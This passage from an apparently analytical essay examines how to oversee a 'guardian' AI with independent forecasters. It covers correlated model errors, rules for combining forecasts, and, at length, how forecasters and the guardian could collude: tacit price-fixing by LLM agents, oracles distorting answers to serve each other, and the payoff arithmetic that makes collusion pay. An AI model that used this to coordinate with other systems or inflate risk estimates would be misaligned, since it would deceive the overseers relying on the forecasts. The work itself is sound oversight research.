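If two forecasters each miss 10% of threats and their misses are independent, 1% of threats are missed by both. If the correlation between their misses, ρ, is 0.5, both miss 5.5% of threats, so the second forecaster catches 45% of what the first one misses instead of 90%. If ρ is 1, the second forecaster catches none of the threats the first one misses.

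### How often language models make the same mistakes

Most of the evidence comes from exam questions and grading tasks rather than forecasts. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from the public leaderboard Helm, and 349 models on 12,032 questions from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face. It measured how often two models chose the same answer when both were wrong, because two good models agree on most questions simply by being right. On Helm, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong options. On the Hugging Face questions, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

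Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure of similarity that allows for accuracy:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

Here c_obs is how often two models agree, and c_exp is how often they would agree if their accuracy were the same but their mistakes were unrelated. Suppose each model answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly. With unrelated mistakes, both would be right on 64% of questions and both wrong on 4%, so c_exp is 0.68. If they actually agree on 84%, κ is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.5. The full measure uses the probabilities the models give to each option, so it can distinguish a confident answer from a near toss-up. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable.

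Later studies converted correlations between models into an effective number of independent models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, and Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested models as judges of text. *SynthAVE* (2026) tested models on labels for products sold online. Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, followed three models' daily calls on shares.

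| Group | Average correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 9 judges from 7 model families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| 10 judges: 5 small models with 2 prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| 3 leading models from different companies (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| 21 combinations of model and prompt (*SynthAVE*) | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| 3 models choosing shares (Zhang) | 0.96 | 1.03 |

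Kohli's nine judges read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the majority view of 100 people. The judges' vote was right 72% of the time, while independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When they agreed unanimously, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, against a predicted 0.02%. Kohli estimates that ten people labelling the same sentences would count as four to six independent people. That estimate treats the people as interchangeable, but it gives some support for adding a human panel as a source of different errors.

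*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) points out that research on language models as forecasters has concentrated on accuracy and not on shared errors. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) found that the strongest general-purpose models make closely correlated predictions, but similar predictions aren't necessarily wrong. Correlations between errors measured against outcomes can also make forecasters look less independent than they are. Suppose two forecasters both correctly give each of a hundred attacks a 2% chance of success. Both are off by 2 points when an attack fails and by 98 points when it succeeds, so their errors are perfectly correlated even though neither has made a mistake.

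The problem is older than language models. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) examined weekly forecasts of Covid-19 cases from many research teams, along with a combination of those forecasts. The median model was 13% more accurate than a simple baseline, and the combination was 34% more accurate. The combination's improvement would have been 97% if the models had been unbiased and their errors independent.

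### Failures that pairwise correlation misses

A board that measures how often pairs of forecasters fail together can still misjudge how often all of them fail together. Suppose three forecasters each miss 50 of 100 threats, and each pair has 25 misses in common. These figures make each pair independent, but they allow the number of threats that all three miss to be anything from 0 to 25.

In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on competition mathematics. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%, whereas a standard statistical model fitted to their pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. No method that picks one of the models' answers, including any vote, could have scored above 94.8%. The 5.2% rate is uncertain because it rests on only 17 problems, but the gap between observed and predicted shared failures also appeared in programming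 tasks.

An average of probabilities need not equal any single forecast, but it must lie between the lowest and the highest. If the true probability of a danger is 12% and every forecaster puts it below 5%, the average will be below 5% too. Unprecedented threats are the most likely to fool every forecaster at once, and a board can't easily find enough of them to test the forecasters on.

### Three models that nearly always said "Buy"

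Zhang's trading study is the closest parallel to shared alarm, because its models leaned in the same direction. From February to November 2026, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek made daily calls on 24 large American companies, mostly in technology, without communicating with each other. When all three made a call on the same share, they unanimously chose Buy 97.0% of the time in calm markets and still did so 95.6% of the time after the market had fallen. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, about the same as a single model, while a majority of independent models of equal accuracy would have been right 64.9% of the time.

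The study covers one market and one kind of company, and it may exaggerate the agreement because it doesn't count advice to hold a share as a call. Buying may also have been sensible in many cases. But Zhang proves that a unanimous verdict is less informative when the forecasters' shared tendency to say Buy is stronger. As that tendency grows, the chance that a share rises after three Buys approaches the chance that any share rises.

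The same holds for warnings. Suppose 2% of suspicious laboratories are making weapons, and three forecasters unanimously raise the alarm for all of those and for 97% of the harmless ones. After three alarms, the chance that a laboratory is making weapons rises only to 2.06%. Someone who treated the alarms as independent confirmation would think it was far higher.

### Why different models fail together

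Developers train their models on much of the same text, so an error that is common on the internet can end up in all of them. Many developers also start from the same base model and adapt it. Kim and colleagues found that, on the Hugging Face questions, two models' agreement on wrong answers was 7.6 percentage points higher if they shared a base architecture and 6.6 points higher if they came from the same company.

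Developers also train models on other models' output, a practice called distillation when the aim is to copy a stronger model's abilities. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, suspect that this practice, along with similar data and training methods, contributes to shared errors, but they didn't test it. Outsiders often can't tell how two models are related. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, with no publicly stated link between the two models.

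When more accurate models err, they are more likely to give the same wrong answer, even if they have different origins. In Kim and colleagues' analysis of Helm, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average gave the same wrong answer on about 13 percentage points more of the questions they both missed. Coming from the same company added only 2 points. The tendency of good models to fail only on the same hard questions seems to explain little of this overlap. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how difficult smaller models found each question, the correlation among leading models hardly changed on one dataset and fell only from 0.42 to 0.38 on another.

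Researchers disagree about whether preference optimisation, which trains a model to give answers that people or automatic graders prefer, leads models to make the same errors. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) attributes shared errors in simulated markets to it, where ten AI traders tended to be right or wrong together. Hossain and colleagues tried a method of this kind on three small models, and the correlation between their errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. Their training was much lighter than that of large companies, so the result doesn't rule out the explanation.

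A guardian's forecasters can also share errors if they all rely on its sensor records. One misleading set of records can make all their forecasts wrong, however differently developers built the forecasters.

### Remedies and their cost in accuracy

Choosing models from different companies does little to make forecasters more independent. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven families, the effective number fell from 2.18 to 1.93. Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs of models from the same family with pairs from different families. With one method of reading the models' beliefs from their internal activity, mixing families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

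In the formula for joint mistakes, part of the overlap comes from each model's own error rate, so lowering the correlation can achieve little. The two forecasters in the example both miss the same 5.5% of threats. Halving their correlation to 0.25 would lower that to 3.3%, while halving each one's miss rate would lower it to 2.6%. A board that gives up too much accuracy to gain diversity can end up with more shared misses.

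Hossain and colleagues found that weaker models can add some independence. In a test of choosing the better of two answers, adding five small models to six leading ones raised the effective number of independent models from 1.9 to 3.8. The vote's accuracy rose from 90.0% to 91.5%, but a vote among only three of the leading models was 93.3% accurate. On a second set of questions, about the safety of answers, the mixed group scored 71.3% and those three scored 68.0%. The leading models were only slightly better than the small ones on these questions, so including the small ones did less harm.

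Tieman and Markou tested a way to measure diversity among models and use it to choose groups. They collected many answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compressed the answers as a computer compresses files. If two models' answers shrink much more when compressed together than when compressed separately, they share patterns. After correcting for length and which characters the models used, Tieman and Markou picked the most diverse groups of five and gave them ordinary exam questions. By majority vote, these groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable groups. They also gave slightly more right answers, 72.4 compared with 71.6.

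The gain is modest, about one wrong answer in ten, but the method suits a guardian because it needs no answer key. When four of the five models had to agree, the diverse groups left more questions unanswered and were no more accurate on the rest. Unanswered questions could leave a guardian without a forecast for a threat.

Designers can also give forecasters different evidence. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that forecasting agents avoid herding and revise their views more substantially when each receives its own share of the evidence. However, each agent then has less information. Adding a different kind of forecaster, such as a prediction market, may help more. *TimeSeek* (2026) compared ten models with prediction markets and found correlations of only 0.19 to 0.41 between the sizes of the models' errors and the markets' errors.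 The model least correlated with the markets also forecast poorly on the questions where the markets were most uncertain, so a low correlation isn't enough reason to include a forecaster.

All these remedies depend on measuring shared error correctly. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) warns that the people who write an answer key may share the models' biases, which would make a shared mistake look correct. Its proposed correction isn't ready for use, because every real panel it examined failed a preliminary test of the method's assumptions.

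Gorbett and colleagues found a partial check for shared errors that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. A tester asks two models about a claim and its opposite, such as "this laboratory makes weapons" and "this laboratory doesn't make weapons". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, this exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both accepted, depending on the dataset. The check can't detect the more dangerous errors, where both models consistently believe the same false claim.

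### Rules for combining forecasts

A board must also decide how to combine several forecasts into one, for example when five forecasters put the danger at 1%, 2%, 2%, 3% and 12%.

| Rule | Combined forecast |
|---|---|
| Median | 2% |
| Average of the log-odds, turned back into a probability | 2.7% |
| Mean | 4% |
| Weighted by record, if the forecaster who said 12% has half the weight | 7% |
| Highest | 12% |

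Under the simple budget rule, the same five forecasts could give the guardian anything from 2 to 12 units of impact, depending on how they are combined, so the board should choose the combining rule before it sees the forecasts.

On ordinary questions, the choice between the mean and the median hardly matters. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) combined ten forecasts per question from one AI system and got Brier scores of 0.1140 with the mean and 0.1138 with the median (lower is better). Both were much better than a single forecast. *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024) used the median of twelve models. Its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of a crowd of 925 people, though on only 31 questions, according to *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026). The median also limits the influence of a biased minority, as it does on a human panel.

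The median can also discard the one forecast that rests on good evidence. In the table, the forecaster who says 12% might have misread a report or might be the only one to have seen it, and the board needs to know which. Suppose five forecasters start at 2% and each sees one clue that doubles the odds, so that each reports about 4%. If they all saw the same clue, 4% is right. If each saw a different, independent clue, the odds should double five times, which gives about 40%. The mean and the median are 4% in both cases, so they can badly understate a danger when forecasters have different evidence.

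**Weighting by record** helps less when forecasters' errors are correlated. Suppose forecaster A is typically wrong by 3 points and B by 4. If their errors are unrelated, the best combination is typically wrong by 2.4 points, by the same arithmetic as for a forecaster that sees the guardian's estimate. If their errors have a correlation of 0.75, the best combination gives B no weight. Forecaster C is as accurate as A, but its errors correlate with A's at 0.9, so adding C would reduce the typical error only to 2.9 points. Adding B to A therefore helps more than adding C, even though B is less accurate, provided that B's errors are unrelated to A's.

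In Kohli's tests, weighting judges by accuracy or by their estimated error patterns recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors. Weights that allowed for correlation recovered 21% on one dataset but did worse than a plain vote on another. Hossain and colleagues trained a program to choose among majority voting and three more elaborate rules, and it chose majority voting on all eight new datasets. A guardian's board would have even less evidence for choosing weights, because it would have to base them on everyday questions and apply them to catastrophes.

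Using the highest forecast as a precaution inflates the threat estimate. If five forecasters are unbiased and independent, with normally distributed errors, the highest of their forecasts is on average 1.16 standard deviations too high. With a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, a true danger of 12% would be estimated at about 15.5% on average. With ten forecasters, the bias rises to 1.54 standard deviations, so anyone who can add forecasters to the group can raise the guardian's budget. Correlation reduces the bias, to 0.82 standard deviations for five forecasters with ρ = 0.5, but only because the group provides less independent information. The board can avoid the inflation by using the median as its estimate and treating an unusually high forecast as a reason to examine that forecaster's evidence.

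### When the best single forecaster beats the group

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, put 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models. The majority vote scored 0.843, while the best model scored 0.905. At least one model correctly answered 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Manrique and colleagues blame these shared errors for the vote's lower score. The weakest model scored only 0.577 but counted as much in the vote as the best, which probably also contributed.

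In two forecasting contests, adding more forecasters did not always improve results. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) reports on a contest to predict how new ventures would perform. The best single model beat every combination the researchers tried, including all 20 models together and mixtures of models and people. Metaculus found in its spring 2026 contest that a team of the top two bots did better than the top bot alone. Larger teams did about equally well up to ten members, and teams bigger than that did worse.

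There are still reasons for a guardian to use more than one forecaster. Researchers can identify the best model after they have the answers, but a board has to choose before a catastrophe, with no record of how the models forecast similar ones. Groups also sometimes outperform their best member, as SynthAVE's 21 judges did even though they counted as only 2.6 independent ones. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* found that, with five forecasts per question, the best plan was to divide them among four different models instead of asking one model five times. A few good forecasters with different weaknesses seem to be a better choice than a large group.

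### Independence from the guardian

Forecasters can be independent of one another and still fail as a check on the guardian if some of them share its errors. Suppose the guardian may raid a laboratory only when it judges the laboratory dangerous and at least two of three forecasters agree. The guardian and the forecasters each mistake 10% of harmless laboratories for dangerous ones.

| The three forecasters | Harmless laboratories that the guardian raids |
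|---|---|
| All copies of the guardian | 10% |
| Independent of one another, but one is a copy of the guardian | 1.9% |
| Copies of one another, but independent of the guardian | 1% |
| Independent of one another and of the guardian | 0.28% |

Replacing one independent forecaster with a copy of the guardian makes wrongful raids nearly seven times as common. The effective number of forecasters is still three, so a board that measured only the forecasters' independence from each other would see no difference. Three identical forecasters that have nothing in common with the guardian would be safer, even though their effective number is one.

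When the guardian and the forecaster must both agree before any action, making their errors independent blocks more necessary actions, because a mistake by either is enough to block one. If each misses 10% of real weapons laboratories, the system fails to act on 19% of them when the errors are independent, compared with 10% when the forecaster is a copy of the guardian. Replacing the single forecaster with a majority vote of three independent ones lowers the 19% to 12.5%, which is a good reason to use several.

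A forecaster that resembles the guardian may also be too easily persuaded by it. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without seeing the correct answers. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for those models' actual accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions, by 51% to 41%. This is a further reason to give forecasters the guardian's raw evidence without its conclusions.

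A forecaster may need to be about as capable as the guardian to understand the guardian's evidence, but capable models tend to make the same mistakes. Building the two from different base models and data would probably help a little. It is safer to measure their independence by giving the guardian and the forecasters the same test questions and rejecting any forecaster whose errors correlate too strongly with the guardian's. The test is valid only if all of them answer as they would in use, and systems that were deliberately coordinating could make themselves look independent.

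## Collusion between forecasters and the guardian

Collusion is coordination that defeats the purpose of keeping systems separate. It requires a common interest, unlike shared error, which requires only a common cause, such as the same training data.

Suppose the guardian and the forecaster both put a danger at 12% when the evidence supports 2%. If they have both misread the same sensor records, better records will bring both of them down to 2%. If they are colluding, the forecaster's own estimate is already 2%, and it reports 12% because it gains from doing so. Overseers can sometimes tell the difference by changing how much the guardian gains from a high forecast. For example, if they halve the budget that the guardian receives for each percentage point of danger, a shared mistake will stay the same size, but an exaggeration that the guardian pays the forecaster to make should shrink.

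### How a common interest returns

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) analysed organisations in which an owner hires a supervisor to report on a worker. In one example, the worker makes parts and the supervisor checks a sample for faults. If the owner pays the supervisor a fixed wage, the supervisor has no reason to lie. But if the worker can secretly reward the supervisor, the reports become worthless and the owner is better off without a supervisor. The flat fee therefore protects a guardian's forecaster only if nobody else can reward it.

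The owner in Tirole's model can recover some of the loss by tying the supervisor's pay to a visible result that depends on the worker's quality. A guardian's overseers will rarely have such a result. A year without a catastrophe is 98% likely if the annual risk is 2% and 88% likely if it is 12%, so it is weak evidence of which forecast was honest.

The hidden reward can take forms other than a bribe. If one company owns both systems, it earns more when customers rely more on the guardian, so it can favour versions of the forecaster that increase this reliance. If the guardian's operators have a say in whether the forecaster keeps its contract, renewal is itself a reward. A long relationship also makes collusion easier, because one side can do a favour now and have it returned later. Tirole suggests this is partly why organisations hire outside consultants and move civil servants between posts,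 and cites studies of French state bodies in which foremen usually sided with their workers against management.

AI adds two more routes to collusion. If the forecaster and the guardian are copies of one model, they probably have the same goals, and each can predict the other from what it would do itself. Systems from different developers might also pick up overlapping goals in training. Bengio, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, argues that agents trained to earn rewards have reason to cooperate whenever their goals overlap. Staying in operation and gaining control are useful for almost any goal, so the overlap could be wide. Bengio offered this in September 2026 as a hypothesis about what had caused incidents in which AI agents coordinated towards goals that nobody had given them.

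### When honesty is the better policy

A small repeated game shows how large a hidden reward has to be. Suppose the forecaster's post is worth w to it in each period, and it can gain an extra g by inflating a forecast for the guardian. The overseers catch it with probability q, and it then loses its post for good. It values each period at a fraction δ of the one before. The future of its post is worth δw/(1 − δ), so honesty is the better policy if

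g ≤ q · δw/(1 − δ).

If w is 10 and δ is 0.9, the future is worth 90 to the forecaster. With a 5% chance of being caught, it stays honest as long as g is no more than 4.5. If g is 6, a forecaster that helps the guardian until it is caught can expect a total of about 110, while an honest one can expect 100. If the chance of being caught falls to 1%, the forecaster will collude for any g above 0.9.

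No court will enforce the bargain, so the guardian must also have a reason to keep it. Suppose an inflated forecast is worth B to the guardian, which gives the reward g afterwards and is as patient as the forecaster. If the guardian withholds the reward, it gets no more help, so giving it is worthwhile if g ≤ δ(1 − q)B. If B is 10, for ten extra units of budget worth 1 each, the guardian will give up to 8.55. Any reward between 4.5 and 8.55 therefore sustains the collusion. If the two deal with each other only once, the guardian has no reason to give the reward, and a forecaster that foresees this has no reason to help.

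A long fixed term thus gives the forecaster more to lose, but it also gives it and the guardian time to build trust. Overseers could keep a forecaster in service for many years while moving it between subjects at unpredictable times, much as Gujarat's auditors had to leave a plant after three years. They could also withhold part of its reward until well after its term ends, so that it still has something to lose in its last period.

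This deterrent suits people better than AI, because the threat of losing its post only deters a forecaster that cares about keeping it. Such a forecaster has a stake in the future, which consequence-invariant training is meant to prevent, and the guardian could exploit that stake with promises or threats. For an AI forecaster, it seems better to remove whatever makes g positive than to raise w.

### Pricing agents that cooperate without messages

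Experiments on pricing show that AI agents can sustain this kind of arrangement without discussing it. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of language-model agents set prices for competing firms over 300 periods. Each agent saw all past prices and its own sales and profits. The instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention cooperation. The agents quickly reached prices well above the competitive level, and with one wording of the instructions their profits came close to a monopolist's. The researchers found the same result with a much newer model, GPT-5.2.

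The agents behaved much as repeated-game theory predicts. When one cut its price, the other tended to cut too, and the effect faded over several periods. Some agents also wrote that they wanted to avoid a price war. To test whether this reasoning affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulation and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then set substantially higher prices.

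Collusion also depends on what the agents can see. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found in *How language model agents reshape price competition* that agents kept prices high when they chose one price per period from a full history that included their rival's prices. Agents that worked from summaries of their own profits and only occasionally updated a set of probabilities for different prices moved towards competition. By analogy, a board could make collusion harder by hiding forecasters' past reports from one another and from the guardian. A prediction market can't work this way because its traders have to see the price.

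Unlike firms that set prices, a forecaster and a guardian do different jobs. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a closer parallel, which Affonso calls "vertical tacit collusion". Online platforms and their sellers independently learn complementary ways to exploit the biases of AI shopping agents, which harms consumers even though the platforms and sellers have made no agreement.

In all these cases the agents profited directly from the outcome. The experiments are good evidence that agents with a common interest can collude without exchanging messages, but they don't show that forecasters with no stake in the outcome would acquire one.

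### Two oracles that serve each other's reward

Pricing agents have many rounds to learn to cooperate. Armstrong argued that two counterfactual oracles might cooperate in a single round. Each oracle is scored only when its own answer is erased. If the erasures are independent, people will usually still read one oracle's answer when the other's is erased. Each oracle could therefore write an answer that, once read, makes events easier for the other to predict.

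Suppose each oracle has a 5% chance of erasure and an honest one scores 60 points when its answer is erased. If people read a helpful answer from the other oracle, the score rises to 95. An oracle that distorts its answer to help the other loses 5 points from its own score. The other oracle could also give help that benefits only a partner that has helped in return. The table shows an oracle's average score when its answer is erased.

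| This oracle | The other is honest | The other helps regardless | The other helps only a helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is honest | 60 | 93 | 60 |
| Helps | 55 | 88 | 88 |

An oracle that uses causal decision theory considers only the effects of its own answer, so it stays honest whether the other oracle is honest or helps. But an oracle might instead reason that another system that thinks the same way will make the same choice. It then helps, because it gets 88 points if both help and only 60 if both are honest. The oracles don't need to communicate, but each must be able to work out how the other reasons.

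Training an oracle to follow causal decision theory doesn't rule out collusion. If the other oracle has visibly committed to cooperating only with an oracle that cooperates, the causal oracle also does best by cooperating. Even if designers can choose how their own oracle reasons, they can't choose how other people's oracles reason.

A guardian would be a more worrying partner in collusion than another oracle, because it can act. Suppose the forecaster reports 12% when the danger is 2%, and in return the guardian works harder whenever a forecast is erased, cutting the danger to 0.1%. The forecaster's expected Brier score improves to 0.0152, from 0.0196 for an honest 2% forecast, even though 12% is far too high. The forecaster would score better still by reporting 0.1%, so it has a reason to break the bargain. Designers can rule the bargain out by ensuring that the guardian does nothing but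 monitor after an erasure. The board's questions are already worded on that assumption.

If one owner controls the oracles, the simplest fix is again to use a single random draw to decide whether to erase all their answers, so that none can help another. Using oracles whose scoring periods don't overlap should also work.

To handle oracles that other people control, Armstrong proposed an oracle that refuses every deal. It first assumes that it will give a fixed default answer, such as a blank, and works out how the other oracles would respond. It then treats those responses as settled and chooses its own best answer. In the example, the other oracle would expect no help in return and would answer honestly, so this one does too. But because the oracle predicts responses to an answer it isn't going to give, its beliefs about the world may be wrong. Armstrong also acknowledged that such a system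 would want to build successors without this restriction, and that it must know which oracle it is. A reader objected that nobody knows how to reliably give a trained model that knowledge.

Another reader pointed out that two oracles might give distorted answers without striking a bargain. If each predicts a world that contains the other, their distorted answers could make each other come true. The reader suggested having each oracle predict a world in which every system that reasons as it does gives a blank answer, but it is hard to define which systems those are.

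Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend checking one low-bandwidth oracle's answer, then rewarding and switching off that oracle before asking the next, to stop the oracles from building a dangerous message out of safe answers. When people can't check the answers separately, Armstrong considers it safer to ask all the oracles at once and in isolation, because an oracle that sees an earlier answer can build on it.

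Exaggerations in separate danger estimates also multiply when the estimates are combined. Suppose a board splits the risk of an attack into three questions with honest answers of 25%, 40% and 20%, which multiply to 2%. If three forecasters each overstate their answer by a factor of 1.8, they report 45%, 72% and 36%, which multiply to nearly 12%. The board should therefore check each answer separately where it can, for example by sending inspectors to see whether a group has the equipment it would need.

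These arguments about oracles have only theoretical support. They assume the systems can model each other's reasoning in detail, and they matter most when forecasters are far more capable than people.

### Drexler's case that collusion is fragile

The researcher Eric Drexler argues, against a common view, that several superintelligent systems would not inevitably act as one. Collusion is easiest among a few similar systems that communicate freely, deal with each other repeatedly, and can succeed even if some refuse to join. Designers can reverse all of these conditions by using many systems with different training and opposing jobs, restricting the channels between them, giving each one isolated questions, and ensuring that collusion fails if a single system defects. Many of these measures also make answers more accurate, so designers have other reasons to adopt them. Drexler claims only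 that some arrangements prevent collusion, so an example of an arrangement that allows it would not refute his argument.

The number of forecasters that must collude depends on how the board uses their forecasts. Suppose five forecasters each have an independent 30% chance of joining a plan to inflate the danger. If the board uses the highest forecast, one is enough, and the plan has an 83% chance of working. If it uses the median, three must join, and the chance is 16%. If any honest forecaster can stop the plan by showing people its evidence, all five must join, and the chance is 0.24%. But if the five are copies that always make the same choice, the chance is 30% under all three rules.

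Critics reply that very capable systems would not choose independently. If twenty of them could all do better by cooperating, they would predict one another well enough to do so, while people, who can't predict them, would be left out of the arrangement. Giving the systems different goals may not help, because two systems with different goals can still both prefer some outcome that is bad for people. Only exactly opposed goals would leave them nothing to gain by cooperating, and nobody knows how to train such goals reliably.

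Drexler answers that this argument treats every intelligent system as an agent with lasting goals, while a system that performs a limited task may have no goal that a trade would advance. That is reasonable for a predictor like Bengio's, if training works as intended, but it doesn't apply to the guardian, which needs goals to do its job. One commentator found Drexler convincing about large, carefully designed groups but still expected two highly capable systems to collude, and a design with one guardian and one forecaster has only two systems.

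Pricing experiments give partial support to both sides. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the number of competing agents and how they differed. They told some "patient" agents to care about long-run profit and others to care only about the present.

| Sellers | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| 2 patient agents | 22% |
| 1 patient and 1 short-sighted agent | 10% |
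| 2 agents, one with less data on past prices | 7% |
| 1 language model and 1 simpler learning algorithm | 2–8% |
| 1 larger and 1 smaller language model | 21% |
| 3 patient agents | 36% |
| 4 patient agents | 11% |
| 5 patient agents | 3% |

Collusion almost disappeared with five sellers, as Drexler would expect, but prices were higher with three sellers than with two. Differences in patience, information and type of algorithm weakened collusion, but a difference in model size did not, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed.

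Using models from different companies may not reduce collusion much either. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, put four agents in each market, using the cheapest models from four providers. When all four agents used the same model, Claude's agents captured 79% of the extra profit available from acting as a monopoly, Gemini's 72% and DeepSeek's 24%. GPT's captured none, because they drifted to prices too high to be profitable. Mixed markets overall were not significantly less collusive than single-model markets. Only a market with one agent from each provider was significantly less collusive than the single-model average.

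Lee also describes a 2026 experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which pairs of agents from different providers colluded about as much as pairs from the same provider. Instructions forbidding collusion did not reduce it, but outside enforcement did. A guardian's board should therefore look for forecasters that differ in kind and in what they know, such as a human panel alongside an AI, and should not rely on a mix of providers or a written ban.

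### Coalitions against the scoring rule

Scoring rules can give forecasters a common interest in misreporting even if the guardian offers them nothing. *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) gives an example of three experts who put the chance of rain at 40%, 50% and 90%. Under a form of the Brier score in which higher is better, honest reports earn them a total of 2.38 if it rains and 1.78 if it doesn't. If they all agree to say 60%, they earn 2.52 or 1.92. They gain 0.14 in either case and can share it so that each of them is better off. *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players* (2012) had already shown that experts who disagree can gain by coordinating their reports in a wide range of cases.

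A guardian's board would lose information this way. If one forecaster has seen evidence that supports a forecast of 90%, the board needs to know that the forecasters disagree, but it can't tell that from three identical reports of 60%.

Hudson's joint scoring removes this gain for two forecasters, because their scores always add up to zero. With three, two of them can still profit at the expense of the third. If the experts who believe 40% and 90% both say 65%, joint scoring gives the pair an extra 0.0625 whether or not it rains, and the third expert loses the same amount. Neyman and Roughgarden designed a payment rule under which no group can guarantee itself a gain. A group's total reward depends only on its average report, and any change to that average lowers the total reward in at least one outcome. *Strictly Proper Scoring Mechanisms Without Expected Arbitrage* (2024) explains that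 experts could still collude under that rule to raise their expected rewards, and sets out to prevent this.

None of these rules accounts for a reward from outside the scoring system. Suppose two forecasters under joint scoring both report 12% when the true risk is 2%. Their scores cancel out, so neither loses anything. If one switches to an honest 2%, it beats the other by 0.01 on average, which is worth 5 units if people value accuracy at 500 times the Brier score, as in the first section. If the guardian offers each forecaster 6 units to keep reporting 12%, both do better by accepting.

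A forecaster that exaggerated alone would lose the same 5 units under an ordinary Brier score. Joint scoring therefore removes a motive that comes from the scores themselves, but it doesn't increase what the forecaster loses by accepting the guardian's offer. Weighting accuracy ten times as heavily would raise that loss to 50 units, but a guardian that could use the extra powers to compensate the forecaster might still make up the loss easily.

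## Turning forecasts into permission to act and auditing them

A guardian AI has no power to act on an honest forecast until a trigger turns the forecast into permission. The simple budget rule does not account for how bad the catastrophe would be, whether the guardian could stop it, or what would be lost by stopping it.

### When an action is worth its cost

An action is worthwhile if

p × L × a > C,

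where p is the probability of the catastrophe if the guardian only monitors, L is the loss it would cause, a is the share of that loss the action would avert, and C is the cost of acting, including any harm the guardian might do. The trigger is therefore a probability of C/(aL).

In the power-grid example, disconnecting the control systems cuts the danger from 12% to 3%, so it averts three quarters of the expected loss. If a successful attack would cost $10 billion and disconnecting costs $750 million, the trigger is a danger of 10%. Disconnecting saves $900 million on average when the danger is 12%, which is more than it costs, but only $150 million when the danger is 2%.

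*Forecast-based financing* (Coughlan de Perez, van den Hurk and colleagues, 2015) derives a similar rule for aid agencies deciding whether to act on a flood forecast, but includes an extra cost for acting in vain, such as lost public trust. If a needless disconnection costs an extra $250 million, the trigger rises to 12.9%, and a 12% forecast is no longer enough.

A guardian that can't influence p, the forecast probability of the threat, may still try to influence a, the share of the loss that acting would avert. If it says that disconnecting averts 75% of the loss when the true figure is 25%, people will set the trigger at a 10% probability when it should be 30%. The forecaster should therefore estimate a as well.

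The formula also gives strange results for very large losses. If the attack would cost $10 trillion, the trigger falls to 0.01%, and few forecasters can tell a 0.01% danger from a 1% one. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 language models on simulated worlds, replaying each one 1,000 times from the same moment to measure how often each event happened. On 940 questions about rare events in a city simulator, the true probability averaged 1.5%, while the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. Under the simple budget rule, a guardian making these forecasts would get 5 to 30 units instead of 1.5, even though the test did not reward overestimates.

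Some of this error was unavoidable. The researchers picked questions that they knew had low probabilities, so a forecaster that was unsure would tend to overestimate. They also asked for the lowest reasoning setting where they could, and more capable models exaggerated less. Still, a guardian that relied on any of these models would be permanently switched on if its trigger were 0.01%. A board shouldn't set a trigger for drastic action below the smallest probability that its forecaster can reliably distinguish from zero.

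### Why most alarms about rare threats are false

Imagine 2,000 unusual laboratories, of which 1 in 200 makes weapons. A forecaster flags 90% of the weapons laboratories and 5% of the harmless ones. It flags 9 of the 10 weapons laboratories and about 100 of the 1,990 harmless ones, so only about 8% of its flags are correct. Someone who hears that the forecaster catches 90% of weapons laboratories could easily think that each flag is 90% likely to be correct.

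A second forecaster with the same error rates could check the flagged laboratories. If its errors are independent of the first one's, about 62% of the laboratories that both flag are real threats. If it's a copy of the first, the share stays at 8%.

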